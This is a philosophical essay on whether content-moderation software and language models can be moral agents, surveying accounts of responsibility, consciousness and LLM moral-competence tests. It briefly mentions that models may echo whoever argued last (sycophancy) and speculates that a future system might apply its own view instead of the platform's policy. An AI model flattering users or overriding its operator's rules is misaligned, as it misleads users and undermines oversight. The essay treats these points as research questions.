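### Responding to reasons

Few moderators test their principles the way Kant recommended. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a more everyday standard for when people are responsible for their actions. They look at an action's "mechanism", the process that leads to it, such as careful thought, a habit or a craving.

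A mechanism is strongly responsive to reasons if the agent would do otherwise whenever there was sufficient reason to. This requirement is too strict, since a man who pours another drink knowing he should stop is still responsible for pouring it. A mechanism is weakly responsive if the agent would do otherwise for a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. Fischer and Ravizza first sketched their account in terms of weak responsiveness, but in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of the book, they moved to an intermediate level, which they call moderate. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out its conditions in *A Problem for Guidance Control*.

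- **Ownership.** The action comes from the agent's own mechanism.
- **Regular receptivity.** With the same mechanism at work, the agent would recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise in a range of situations that form an understandable pattern. Some of these must be moral reasons.
- **Weak reactivity.** In at least one possible situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. This needn't be a moral reason.

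The pattern matters because someone might see that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket but not that $6 million is. Without some explanation for this, it would be hard to hold her responsible for what she paid. Fischer and Ravizza require only one situation for reactivity because they think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to all of them, a claim many commentators reject.

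Todd and Tognazzini object that someone can meet all these conditions and still be unable to see the reason that matters. Their example is Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't recognise yours. His mechanism responds to plenty of reasons, yet it seems unfair to blame him for missing one he couldn't see. They suggest that readers who find Tony implausible imagine someone who responds to every kind of reason except pain. One possible remedy is to require that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against his action.

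This addition matters for content removal. A reviewer may respond to many kinds of moral reasons, but if she can't read the caption on the air-strike footage and nobody translates it, she can't recognise that the user posted the video to expose an abuse.

### Agents without minds

A much less demanding account is that of Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, who defend a "mind-less morality". They require three things of an agent:

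- **Interactivity.** It responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Independence.** It can change its state without a stimulus. Floridi and Sanders call this "autonomy", but it is closer to the engineer's sense than to Kant's.
- **Adaptability.** It can change the rules by which its state changes.

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. The agent is good if all its actions stay within some moral threshold, and evil if any action violates that threshold. A moral agent does not need free will, emotions or mental states, so animals and organisations can qualify. An email filter that updates itself overnight and learns from the messages users mark as spam can also qualify.

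Whether something meets these conditions depends on how one describes it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's view of a system with the designer's. Software may look adaptable to a user even though its designer knows it follows a fixed table of rules. The paper argues that such software isn't a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

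Floridi and Sanders distinguish being the source of good or evil from being responsible for it, and they think responsibility requires the right intentions. Véliz replies that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating her as open to praise and blame. The dispute is partly about words, but a defender of the agent requirement wants somebody who can recognise moral reasons, which a learning email filter cannot do. If "moral agent" meant what Floridi and Sanders mean by it, premise 2 would rule out very little software.

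Moor's classification is more useful because it separates several possible meanings of "ethical agent". He first published it in 2006 and repeated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

- **Ethical impact agents** have effects that matter morally. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have moral considerations built into their design, as a cash machine does when it has to pay out the right amount.
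- **Explicit ethical agents** can identify and process moral information in a variety of situations, and find sensible resolutions when principles conflict.
- **Full ethical agents** can make moral judgments about a wide variety of situations, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which means having thoughts that are about things. Normal adults are the main example.

A spam filter is an ethical impact agent, and an implicit one if its designers built in safeguards for honest traders. Software that could weigh survivors' safety against the value of evidence would be an explicit ethical agent. Moor thinks such an agent could act from ethical principles, not merely in accordance with them, even without consciousness. He compares it to a chess program, which isn't conscious but plays well because it gets the right information and processes it properly. In *Four Kinds of Ethical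 Robots*, he responds similarly to the worry that robots lack empathy, arguing that they could infer what people feel by using a theory of human needs, including the behaviour that reveals them. He considers robots' lack of common sense a more serious problem.

Moor's comparison with chess is weaker than his argument needs, because a chess move is good or bad regardless of who makes it or why. Someone who thinks that moral agency involves caring about people won't accept good decisions as proof of it. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker kinds of ethical agent aren't agents at all. Véliz thinks that explicit and full ethical agents are the same thing, because nothing without feelings could identify moral problems and respond to them adequately.

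### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human but has no conscious experience. It pulls its hand from a hot stove and screams, but feels no pain. Véliz's moral zombies also give to charity, betray their friends and apologise, without feeling sympathy or guilt. Doing good and harm does not by itself make them moral agents, since hurricanes do both. Véliz asks whether they could be moral agents, and thinks the answer will apply to algorithms, which resemble moral zombies within the limited range of things they do.

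She starts with eight senses of "autonomy" that Arpaly distinguished, and rejects six as tests of moral agency.

| Sense of autonomy | Why Véliz rejects it as a test |
|---|---|
| Acting without other people's help | Tornadoes do this |
| Thinking independently | Chess computers do this, in a sense |
| Having a right to self-determination | The right protects moral agents and doesn't make anyone into one |
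| Acting on one's true convictions | A person who just imitates others is still a moral agent |
| Identifying with one's own desires and acts | So is a calm person who loses her temper, which is out of character |
| Living up to a heroic ideal, such as the Stoics' | Most competent adults would fail |

That leaves self-governance and responsiveness to reasons. Véliz thinks self-governance depends on responsiveness to reasons, because a being that can't understand reasons can't govern itself in any way that matters morally. She imagines a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The woman's sore arms give a kind neighbour a reason to help, but they only trigger an instruction in the robot. Similarly, the algorithms that find poor and anxious people to target with adverts for worthless college courses don't consider whether this is right, and they can't refuse on moral grounds.

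Véliz thinks that both failures come from a lack of sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Her argument has five steps.

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for a moral reason requires understanding why a harm or benefit matters, and caring about it.
3. Only a being that has felt pleasure and pain can do this.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
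5. So they aren't moral agents.

Véliz supports step 3 in two ways. First, she argues that feelings help people understand what they might do. When people think about injuring someone, they remember what pain is like and flinch, so their feelings work like a laboratory for testing possible actions. Second, following David Hume, she holds that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally, and that people also need feelings. A machine without feelings might have a list of "values" with a number beside each without valuing anything.

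Véliz rejects the view that whatever behaves like a moral agent in every respect is one, because programmers can give a machine only substitutes for moral reasons. A robot instructed never to make people cry wouldn't vaccinate children, and if its programmers added an exception for vaccines, it would fail in some other case. Robots that follow lists of rules may fail in this way, but a moral zombie by definition does whatever a human would do, so it would vaccinate the children. Véliz also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, designers will escape blame. That is a good reason to describe algorithms carefully, but it isn't evidence about what moral agency requires.

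### Must one have felt a harm to know it is wrong?

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain and may burn a hand without noticing. Suppose one of them works as a content reviewer and removes a video that shows teenagers how to burn a classmate. She knows that burns make other people scream and that they would do almost anything to stop the pain. It would be strange to deny that she understands why burning someone is wrong.

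Véliz writes that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires "experiential knowledge of pain". Taken literally, this implies that the reviewer doesn't understand this. But Véliz also says that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because a general sense of pleasure and pain is enough. She could therefore say that the reviewer has been frightened, lonely or humiliated, and can work out from this what it must be like to be burned.

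People also understand harms that they have never experienced. A woman born blind has never lost her sight, but she knows why blinding someone would be wrong. No moderator has experienced death, but moderators know that killing a sleeping man would be a grave wrong even if he felt nothing. Several of the wrongs in content removal don't depend on the victim feeling anything either. If a platform deletes evidence of a war crime before the victims' families learn that it exists, it wrongs those families even if they never find out.

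So step 3 is false if it means that one must have felt a particular harm to grasp that it is wrong. But perhaps a being to which nothing had ever mattered couldn't understand what it is for anything to matter to someone else. This weaker version of step 3 is more plausible, though no human example can test it, because every human reviewer has had feelings and cared about something.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects even the weaker claim. She distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which means that information is available for memory and reasoning. A zombie has only access consciousness, but she argues that this is enough for it to act, have moral concepts and moral understanding, and respond to moral reasons.

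Semler's account of desire directly challenges Véliz's use of Hume. According to Semler, the Humean theory popular today defines desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action, not by any feeling. Thea, for example, may want a marker to write on a whiteboard but feel no longing for it. Véliz could reply that Thea wants the marker only because of something she does feel, such as the pleasure of teaching. Semler doubts that Thea's ultimate aims have to involve a feeling either. If Semler is right, a zombie could have desires, and Véliz can't rely on Hume alone to show that it lacks moral motivation.

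Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency because people are good at telling who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. Since people reasonably believe that other humans are conscious, Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. But consciousness might be necessary for moral agency even if nobody checks for it, just as gold has to have a particular atomic number even though people could recognise gold long before anyone knew about that number.

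Other philosophers are divided. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that it is irrational to praise or punish anything that can't feel pride or shame. This may show that blaming a zombie is pointless, but it doesn't show that the zombie can't recognise a moral reason. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, describes Levy's view that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it moral significance. A zombie could satisfy this condition if being conscious of a fact just means having the information available. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, think that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that a being could be autonomous even if nothing was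 good or bad for it, though he acknowledges plausible views on which autonomy requires consciousness.

### Whether a company can be a moral agent

A company is the most familiar example of a possible moral agent that has no feelings of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible for a choice if it faces options that are morally better or worse, has the understanding and evidence to judge them, and has enough control to choose between them.

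They also argue that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose a platform's rule protects footage only if it documents an abuse and doesn't endanger survivors. Three panel members vote on the air-strike footage.

| | Documents an abuse? | Safe for survivors? | Keep it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
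| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company follows the majority on each of the first two questions, it keeps the footage up, even though most of the panel would remove it. So the company's conclusion isn't just the view of most of the panel's members, and a complaint that the company reasoned badly might not apply to any one of them.

However, Semler points out that companies have conscious members even if the companies themselves aren't conscious. A critic can say that a company understands moral reasons only because its staff do. That seems right, but whether the staff's understanding affects what the company does depends on how the company works. The company can respond to moral reasons if moderators' objections to an unjust rule reach people who can change it, but not if managers delete the objections unread, however thoughtful the moderators are.

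Treating companies as moral agents could make the agent requirement very easy to satisfy. If the company counts as the decision-maker, every automated removal is a moral agent's decision, even when nobody has looked at the post. A defender can use Moor's point that delegating a decision means giving up some control over it. The company decided to use the software and set its threshold, but it never considered the air-strike footage. Premise 2 therefore has to require that the agent consider the particular case, not just own the system.

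### Five candidates

Most of these philosophers didn't discuss all five cases in the table, so many entries are inferences from their conditions. The reviewer is a normal adult who removes whatever her screen highlights because she has a quota to meet.

| Account | Young child | Psychopath | Moral zombie | Scripted reviewer | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Not yet | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
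| Fischer and Ravizza | Partly | Probably not | Yes, if recognising reasons needs no feelings | Depends how she decides | Yes, if objections can change its decisions |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moor's explicit agent | Partly | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Moor's full agent | Not yet | Probably | No | Yes | No |
| Véliz | Not yet | Not fully | No | Yes | No |

A four-year-old may stop pulling the cat's tail when it yowls, so she responds to some reasons, but she understands few moral reasons. Semler thinks toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Véliz can agree, because she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not sufficient.

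Véliz says the same about psychopaths, who feel pleasure and pain but little guilt or sympathy. They can report what other people consider wrong without seeing it as a reason to act differently. She suggests that dulled feeling may be part of the explanation, and cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous, though the link might have another cause. Psychopaths are a harder case for Kant, who didn't think morality depended on sympathy. If a psychopath can see that he couldn't want everyone to act on his principle, and can stop himself for that reason, he has moral autonomy, but it is doubtful whether many can.

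The zombie behaves exactly as a normal adult would in every possible situation, so its pattern of responses to reasons is as understandable as anyone's. Whether it counts as a moral agent depends almost entirely on whether moral agency requires feelings.

The reviewer qualifies on most of the accounts because they depend on what she is capable of. Fischer and Ravizza instead consider the mechanism that actually produced her decision. Her habit still responds to some reasons if she would stop when the screen highlighted a harmless wedding photo. If she no longer looks at the posts, it responds to hardly any, although she might be responsible for having let herself work that way.

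### The capacity to refuse

These results create a dilemma for defenders of the agent requirement. If a decision has to come from someone actually weighing moral reasons, the scripted reviewer's decisions fail the requirement, even though it was supposed to favour people like her over software. But if matching a post against a highlighted word and pressing "remove" is enough, a simple program can do that too.

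Defenders can reply that the reviewer still has a capacity the program lacks. She can decide that a removal is wrong and refuse to make it, report the rule to her manager, or resign. Véliz says the college-advert algorithms can't do this. On this view, as in Skerker and colleagues' argument about soldiers, the capacity matters even when she doesn't use it.

It is hard to see why a capacity the reviewer doesn't use should matter to the user. A juror who sleeps through a trial still has the capacity to weigh evidence, but the defendant would rightly complain that the juror didn't use it. A user has a similar complaint when a reviewer removes their footage while paying attention to the time instead of the footage.

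The reviewer's job may also leave her little opportunity to use the capacity. At 30 seconds a post, she could approve 960 removals in an eight-hour shift, so a quota of 900 leaves her half an hour to spare. If each refusal takes an extra five minutes because she has to write an explanation, she can refuse six removals a day without missing her quota. At the error rate in the invented example, where 18,000 of the software's 110,000 recommended removals were wrong, about 147 of her 900 would be mistakes. She could correct only about 4% of them, even if she recognised every one.

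The reply is more convincing about extreme orders. If a platform told its moderators to remove every post by members of an ethnic minority, some would probably refuse, resign or tell a journalist, while a filter would remove the posts at once. This is an advantage of employing people, though a determined company could replace the moderators who objected. But the advantage doesn't depend on a person making each decision, because engineers and auditors who could see what the software was removing might also refuse to cooperate.

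Defenders would do better to require that the decider be able to weigh moral reasons and have a fair opportunity to do so, including enough time, the relevant context and the authority to say no. The scripted reviewer then fails this requirement because of how the platform employs her, which the platform could change. If 20,000 of a million flagged posts call for moral weighing, reviewing them would take about 1,670 hours at five minutes each, compared with about 170 hours at 30 seconds each.

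## Whether automated systems meet the requirement

A platform can easily give software the context and authority that a hurried reviewer lacks, and software doesn't get tired. But software may be unable to weigh moral reasons at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral agency from moral competence, which is the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and reach a suitable judgment. If software lacks moral competence, premise 3 is true, because moral autonomy includes the capacity to recognise moral reasons. If software judges well, defenders of the premise have to show that it lacks something else that moral autonomy requires.

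### Moral judgment and rules

Before they turned to acting for the right reasons, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that a machine could never exercise moral judgment.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can turn that judgment into rules.
2. People can't turn moral judgment into rules.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgment.

Step 2 comes from philosophers such as John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that any moral code, however carefully written, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Dancy thinks that good moral judgment responds to the details of each case and doesn't rely on general principles. On this view, known as moral particularism, a feature that counts against an act in one case may count in favour of it in another. For example, a survivor's visible face is a reason to remove the air-strike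 footage, but a missing child's visible face is a reason to leave up a family's appeal, because people need to be able to recognise the child.

Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgment requires instead of rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and particular judgments until they fit together. They think a computer can't have any of these, and they cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that no list of instructions could reproduce the unspoken knowledge behind human decisions.

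Step 1 is doubtful for systems that learn from examples. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, distinguish top-down systems, which designers program with a moral theory, from bottom-up systems, which generalise from many cases. They point out that people also struggle to write down how to play the board game Go like an expert, yet programs have learned to play that well. The comparison is imperfect, because a Go program can learn from wins and losses, while a system that learns moral judgment may have only people's verdicts to learn from, including the bad ones. But the example shows that a machine can learn a skill that nobody has put into rules.

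Purves and colleagues could reply that a trained system still follows a rule, because it runs a fixed calculation with billions of numbers in it. If that counts as a rule, step 1 still holds, but step 2 becomes the claim that no calculation of any length could match a good person's judgments. McDowell's observation about codes that people draw up doesn't support such a strong claim. The claim would also imply that no calculation could reproduce what a brain does when someone judges well, which is much more controversial than saying that every moral code has gaps.

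A program that learns from examples may even find rules that people had missed. Formosa and Ryan describe MedEthEx, an advice program for medical ethics. Its designers, Anderson and Anderson, claim that it used experts' judgments to derive a principle nobody had stated before. If they are right, a machine can help people put some moral judgment into rules, at least in a narrow field.

The argument from rules therefore shows why a platform can't check a language model by reading its rules and has to test it instead, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to judge the footage well.

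### Good answers and good reasons

Early studies found that models' moral answers impressed people. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite Aharoni and colleagues (2024) to support the view that ordinary training had given language models at least a certain kind of moral reasoning. They also report Dillion and colleagues' (2025) finding that a model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, many ordinary people have preferred an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the Ethicist column in the New York Times. But perceived expertise is a weak test, because people may prefer appealing answers to well-reasoned ones.

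In 2026 Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for better tests. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing suitable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The two are hard to tell apart in a language model, which may be reproducing a discussion from its training data. Freire and colleagues report that Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. The proposed remedy is to ask questions the model can't have seen, such as a puzzle about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

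The roadmap also recommends changing one detail of a case at a time. A competent judge's verdict should change only when the detail is morally relevant. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. For the air-strike footage, it should matter whether the survivors' faces are blurred, but not which day the footage is uploaded. Models have failed simpler checks than this. In one case the roadmap describes, they gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief reply.

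A further difficulty is pluralism. UAB Reporter describes it as variation in moral norms between cultures, so tests may have to vary too. Freire and colleagues describe a different problem, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable one. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

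### Verdicts, reasons and consistency

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, worry that existing evaluations rely too heavily on testing whether a model reaches the same verdicts as people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used real dilemmas to compare models with people, on both their verdicts and the values they appealed to. The models matched people's verdicts where most people agreed. Where people disagreed, the models didn't capture the range of views, and they drew on a narrower set of values, though prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap.

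This may be a problem for the comedian's advert, which people would probably disagree about. But a reviewer also gives only one verdict, and nobody thinks she judges badly because she doesn't represent everyone who disagrees with her. The narrower range of values is more worrying, because a decider may overlook a consideration that would have changed the verdict.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) test reasons instead, scoring whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weights them, connects them to moral reasons, combines them into a coherent judgment, and recognises when it needs more information. They object that most tests use ready-made stories that highlight what matters. A test might describe "a video of dead civilians that a witness posted to expose a war crime", while a platform might receive a 40-second clip of smoke and shouting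 with an ambiguous caption. Zhu and Lazar say that, under favourable conditions, the models in this study did as well as people or better. They also cite the study as one of several arguing that morally irrelevant factors can shift models' judgments.

Other researchers test consistency. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that adding incidental emotional details could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes testing consistency systematically by generating short stories about different moral concerns in different social settings, then checking whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead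 of comparing models with people.

Consistency tests have the advantage that nobody has to decide which answer is right, but for the same reason, they can't show that a model judges well. For example, a model that always ignored survivors' safety would get a perfect score.

### A dispute over 1,000 dilemmas

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) tests how models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a rubric of points that a good analysis should cover. In the 500 public dilemmas, each rubric has 10 to 30 points, and a language model checks an answer against them one at a time. The models' answers typically covered only about 60% to 75% of the points.

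Zhu and Lazar think this made the models look worse than they are, because the philosophers wrote lists while the models wrote essays. They gave seven models the philosophers' task of writing rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. The table shows how much of the philosophers' rubrics each model covered, with points weighted by importance.

| Model | In its essay | In its own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
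| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier results suggested. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' original rubrics were not general enough by MoReBench's own standard, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

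However, the four small models did surprisingly well at writing rubrics. In the essays, the three large models beat them by an average of 15 points, but in the rubrics the gap was under three. If the large models are better at moral reasoning, writing a rubric hardly measures what makes them better. Zhu and Lazar accept that a rubric shows what a model knows, while an essay shows whether it can organise that knowledge into a reasonable answer. With the air-strike footage, reaching a reasonable answer is the difficult part. Almost anyone can say that survivors' safety and evidence of a crime both matter, but the reviewer has to decide which matters more in this case.

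Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, they also found 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made, a ratio of 2.26. GPT-5.4 helped to identify these points, and its rubrics had by far the highest ratio, 4.44. Leaving out those rubrics lowers the overall ratio only to 2.1, so they don't explain the result. But a longer list isn't necessarily better, because a reviewer who thinks of 20 considerations may judge worse than one who sees the two that matter.

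These results make it hard to defend premise 3 by saying that models can't identify moral considerations. There is less evidence that they weigh those considerations well, and the effect of irrelevant details suggests that they sometimes don't. People are also inconsistent, so a fair test would give tired moderators the same reworded cases.

### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Keshet (2026) argues that a model could pass every test of moral competence and still not be a moral agent.

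1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and can't regard their outputs as their own.
5. So language models can't be morally responsible.

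Keshet illustrates the first part of step 2 with a thermometer. Someone who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because its reading means something to the people who look at it and nothing to the thermometer. Keshet thinks a model's words are like that reading.

To support step 4, Keshet describes how a model produces text. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, then selects one. If it gives "remove" a probability of 70% and "keep" 30%, random selection will keep the footage about three times in ten. Engineers can change these probabilities with a setting called temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "remove" to 84%. They can also have the model always select the most likely word. Keshet argues that random selection only makes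 an output unpredictable and doesn't amount to choosing, which requires the agent to stand behind what it does.

That is true, but it doesn't show that the model never chooses. If anything in the model resembles a choice, it happens earlier, in the process that made "remove" more likely than "keep". Keshet answers that this process is only a matter of statistical patterns. He thinks models that write out intermediate steps before answering don't deliberate either, because they select among possible answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising anything as a reason.

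Sekatskaya (2026) replies to this kind of argument in *Against Coercion*. As a functionalist, she thinks a state counts as a belief or desire because of what it does, whatever it is made of. She argues that critics confuse the task developers train a model on, predicting text, with the mechanism the model uses to do it. If the best way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world, training may produce something that works like understanding. She cites Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found an internal workspace in Claude models that handles complex problems before any words appear.

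Sekatskaya argues that current models already meet Fischer and Ravizza's least demanding standard, weak reasons-responsiveness. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. Someone who has to comment on a friend's mediocre novel faces the same conflict and needs a creative compromise. Sekatskaya thinks no fixed procedure could handle such cases unless the model could keep track of people's reasons.

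She thinks weak responsiveness is enough to meet the reasons-responsiveness condition for agency, but doesn't think current models are full agents. Full agency also requires self-preservation, the ability to act without being asked, beliefs and intentions that last over time, and a stable character. She places current models somewhere in the middle of a spectrum.

Her standard for responding to reasons is probably too low for the agent requirement. Fischer and Ravizza themselves replaced it with one that requires the reasons an agent recognises to form an understandable pattern. This makes the consistency tests relevant to autonomy as well as competence. If a sad but irrelevant detail can change a model's verdict, it is hard to find such a pattern in what the model treats as a reason.

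Keshet accepts that free will may consist in responding to reasons, so he and Sekatskaya disagree mainly about whether anything in a model counts as recognising a reason. He points out that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, with no way to reconcile the two. Better models might become more consistent, but he would say they were only simulating commitment more convincingly. The dispute would then be about whether words can mean something to a system that may feel nothing. This is close to the disagreement between Véliz and Semler about consciousness.

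### Persuaded or prompted

Véliz says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with reasons. That is clearly true of a classifier that compares a score with a threshold. But suppose a language model removes the air-strike footage, the user explains that he posted it to expose an attack on civilians, and the model restores it behind a warning screen. In this case, the explanation changed the model's decision and was a good reason to change it.

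A user's explanation can change a model's decision without persuading it, just as a password changes what a computer does. A reason persuades someone only if she changes her mind because of how it bears on the question. A platform could test for this by adding the explanation that a video documents abuses to 100 removed videos that do and 100 removed clips of gore that don't. If the model restored 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, its decisions would depend on whether the explanation fitted the video. If it restored 90 and 85, the fit would make little difference.

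Evaluators could also check that rewording a reason doesn't change its effect, and that an irrelevant plea, such as that the user's mother has just died, has no effect. The model should reach the same verdict when the footage comes from the other side in the war. Sekatskaya warns that developers train models on the preferences of human raters, which rewards the models for repeating users' opinions back to them. To test for this, an evaluator could argue for removing the footage, then for restoring it, then for removing it again. A model that agreed every time without new information would only be agreeing with whoever spoke last, and some human reviewers would fail this test too.

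Researchers could also look inside the model. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered this representation, the model's behaviour changed. Researchers might similarly look for a representation of the footage as evidence of an abuse, and alter it to see whether the verdict changed. This would be better evidence than the model's own explanation. However, Freire and colleagues caution that finding information inside a model doesn't by itself show that the model uses it properly.

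If a model passed all these tests, Véliz's remark would no longer be a separate objection. She could still say that the model doesn't care about civilians, but that is her argument about feeling.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that tests of behaviour can't settle whether an automated system meets the requirement. On this view, making a commitment means having a position in a practice in which others can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word. If a reviewer restores footage that she should have removed, her supervisor can ask her to justify the decision and may stop trusting her with such cases. Fenoglio holds that software has no such position, however well it reasons, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

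Fenoglio's account explains why a user can't hold a model to its word, but it makes agency depend too much on how others treat someone. Courts in slave societies often refused to hear enslaved people's testimony or recognise their contracts, yet those people still recognised moral reasons and acted on them. Fenoglio could answer that enslaved people held one another to account whatever the courts did. But even someone alone on an island could decide not to torture a bird because it would suffer.

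### Values from training and from upbringing

Even if a model responds to moral reasons, its developers may have given it that response. Governing oneself seems to require values of one's own. If a hypnotist made a moderator care about survivors, people would hesitate to credit the moderator with the decisions that followed, however good they were.

According to Sekatskaya, models get their values partly by learning patterns from human writing and partly from training that rewards some answers and penalises others. Developers may also give a model a written "constitution" and train it to use this to criticise and revise its answers. She doesn't count separate filters that block a model's output as part of its values. That seems right, since disabling the "restore" button on a reviewer's screen doesn't change the reviewer's opinion of the footage.

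Children don't choose their first values either. Parents praise and punish them long before they can object, and some parents set out to produce a particular kind of adult. If values that come from outside could never become one's own, nobody would have moral autonomy.

Sekatskaya thinks the important question is how an agent's values change later. On her account, an agent changes freely when the change comes from within and fits its "personality frame", meaning its basic reasoning abilities, stable preferences and higher-order goals. An outsider who overwrites the agent's values is manipulating it. Suppose a woman's parents taught her to tell the truth and that decent people don't criticise the army. After a year of reviewing war footage, she decides they were wrong about the army, because she believes in telling the truth. Sekatskaya's account would treat this change as free, even though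 both values came from her parents.

A current model can do something similar only within narrow limits. In one conversation, it may accept an argument that a rule is unjust. The change usually disappears when the conversation ends, unless the platform saves it or uses it in training. Sekatskaya follows Beckmann and Butlin in treating each conversation as the most plausible candidate for an individual mind. If that is right, the system that removed the footage and the one that hears the appeal are different agents, even if they run on the same model. The developer can also retrain the model at any time, while parents have no such control over a grown-up daughter.

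Sekatskaya also asks when a value belongs to an agent deeply enough to last. She imagines a pill that would stop people from caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, because they identify with the value. A future system that could rewrite itself might likewise choose to keep its concern for people. But refusing the pill doesn't show that a value is autonomous. A fanatic raised in a cult from birth would refuse a pill that cured his fanaticism. It would be better evidence of autonomy if the agent could examine the value, understand the case against it and give it up for a good reason.

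Training therefore raises the same doubt as upbringing, but more seriously, because a developer has far more control and a current model has far less opportunity to revise what it learned. This supports premise 3 for the systems that platforms use now, but would support it less well for a system that kept what it learned from hard cases and could challenge its developer's rules. A platform might not want such a system, since the system might apply its own view of graphic footage instead of the platform's policy.

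### The case for building moral machines

Formosa and Ryan argue that developers should build artificial moral agents for some purposes. They mostly have in mind what Moor called explicit ethical agents, which needn't be conscious. They are replying to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who think developers should aim for safe machines instead. A lift door, for example, should have a sensor that stops it from closing on people, but doesn't need to reason about ethics.

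Formosa and Ryan agree that safety is enough for lifts and toasters. But they think it isn't enough when a machine could cause harm by doing nothing, when it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value. Their example is EthEl, a system that deals with patients who refuse their medicine. A machine designed only for safety might insist that the patient take it, while EthEl weighs the possible harm against the patient's right to decide. Formosa and Ryan think a machine should be able to make such judgments when people can't, or would be too slow or inefficient.

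All three conditions can hold in content removal. Leaving a threat up causes harm through inaction, and the air-strike footage sets survivors' safety against the public's interest in evidence. The condition that people can't make the judgment is less clearly met. Formosa and Ryan rely heavily on the example of self-driving cars, where there is no time to consult anyone before a crash, but a platform can usually put a warning screen over a video while a person considers it.

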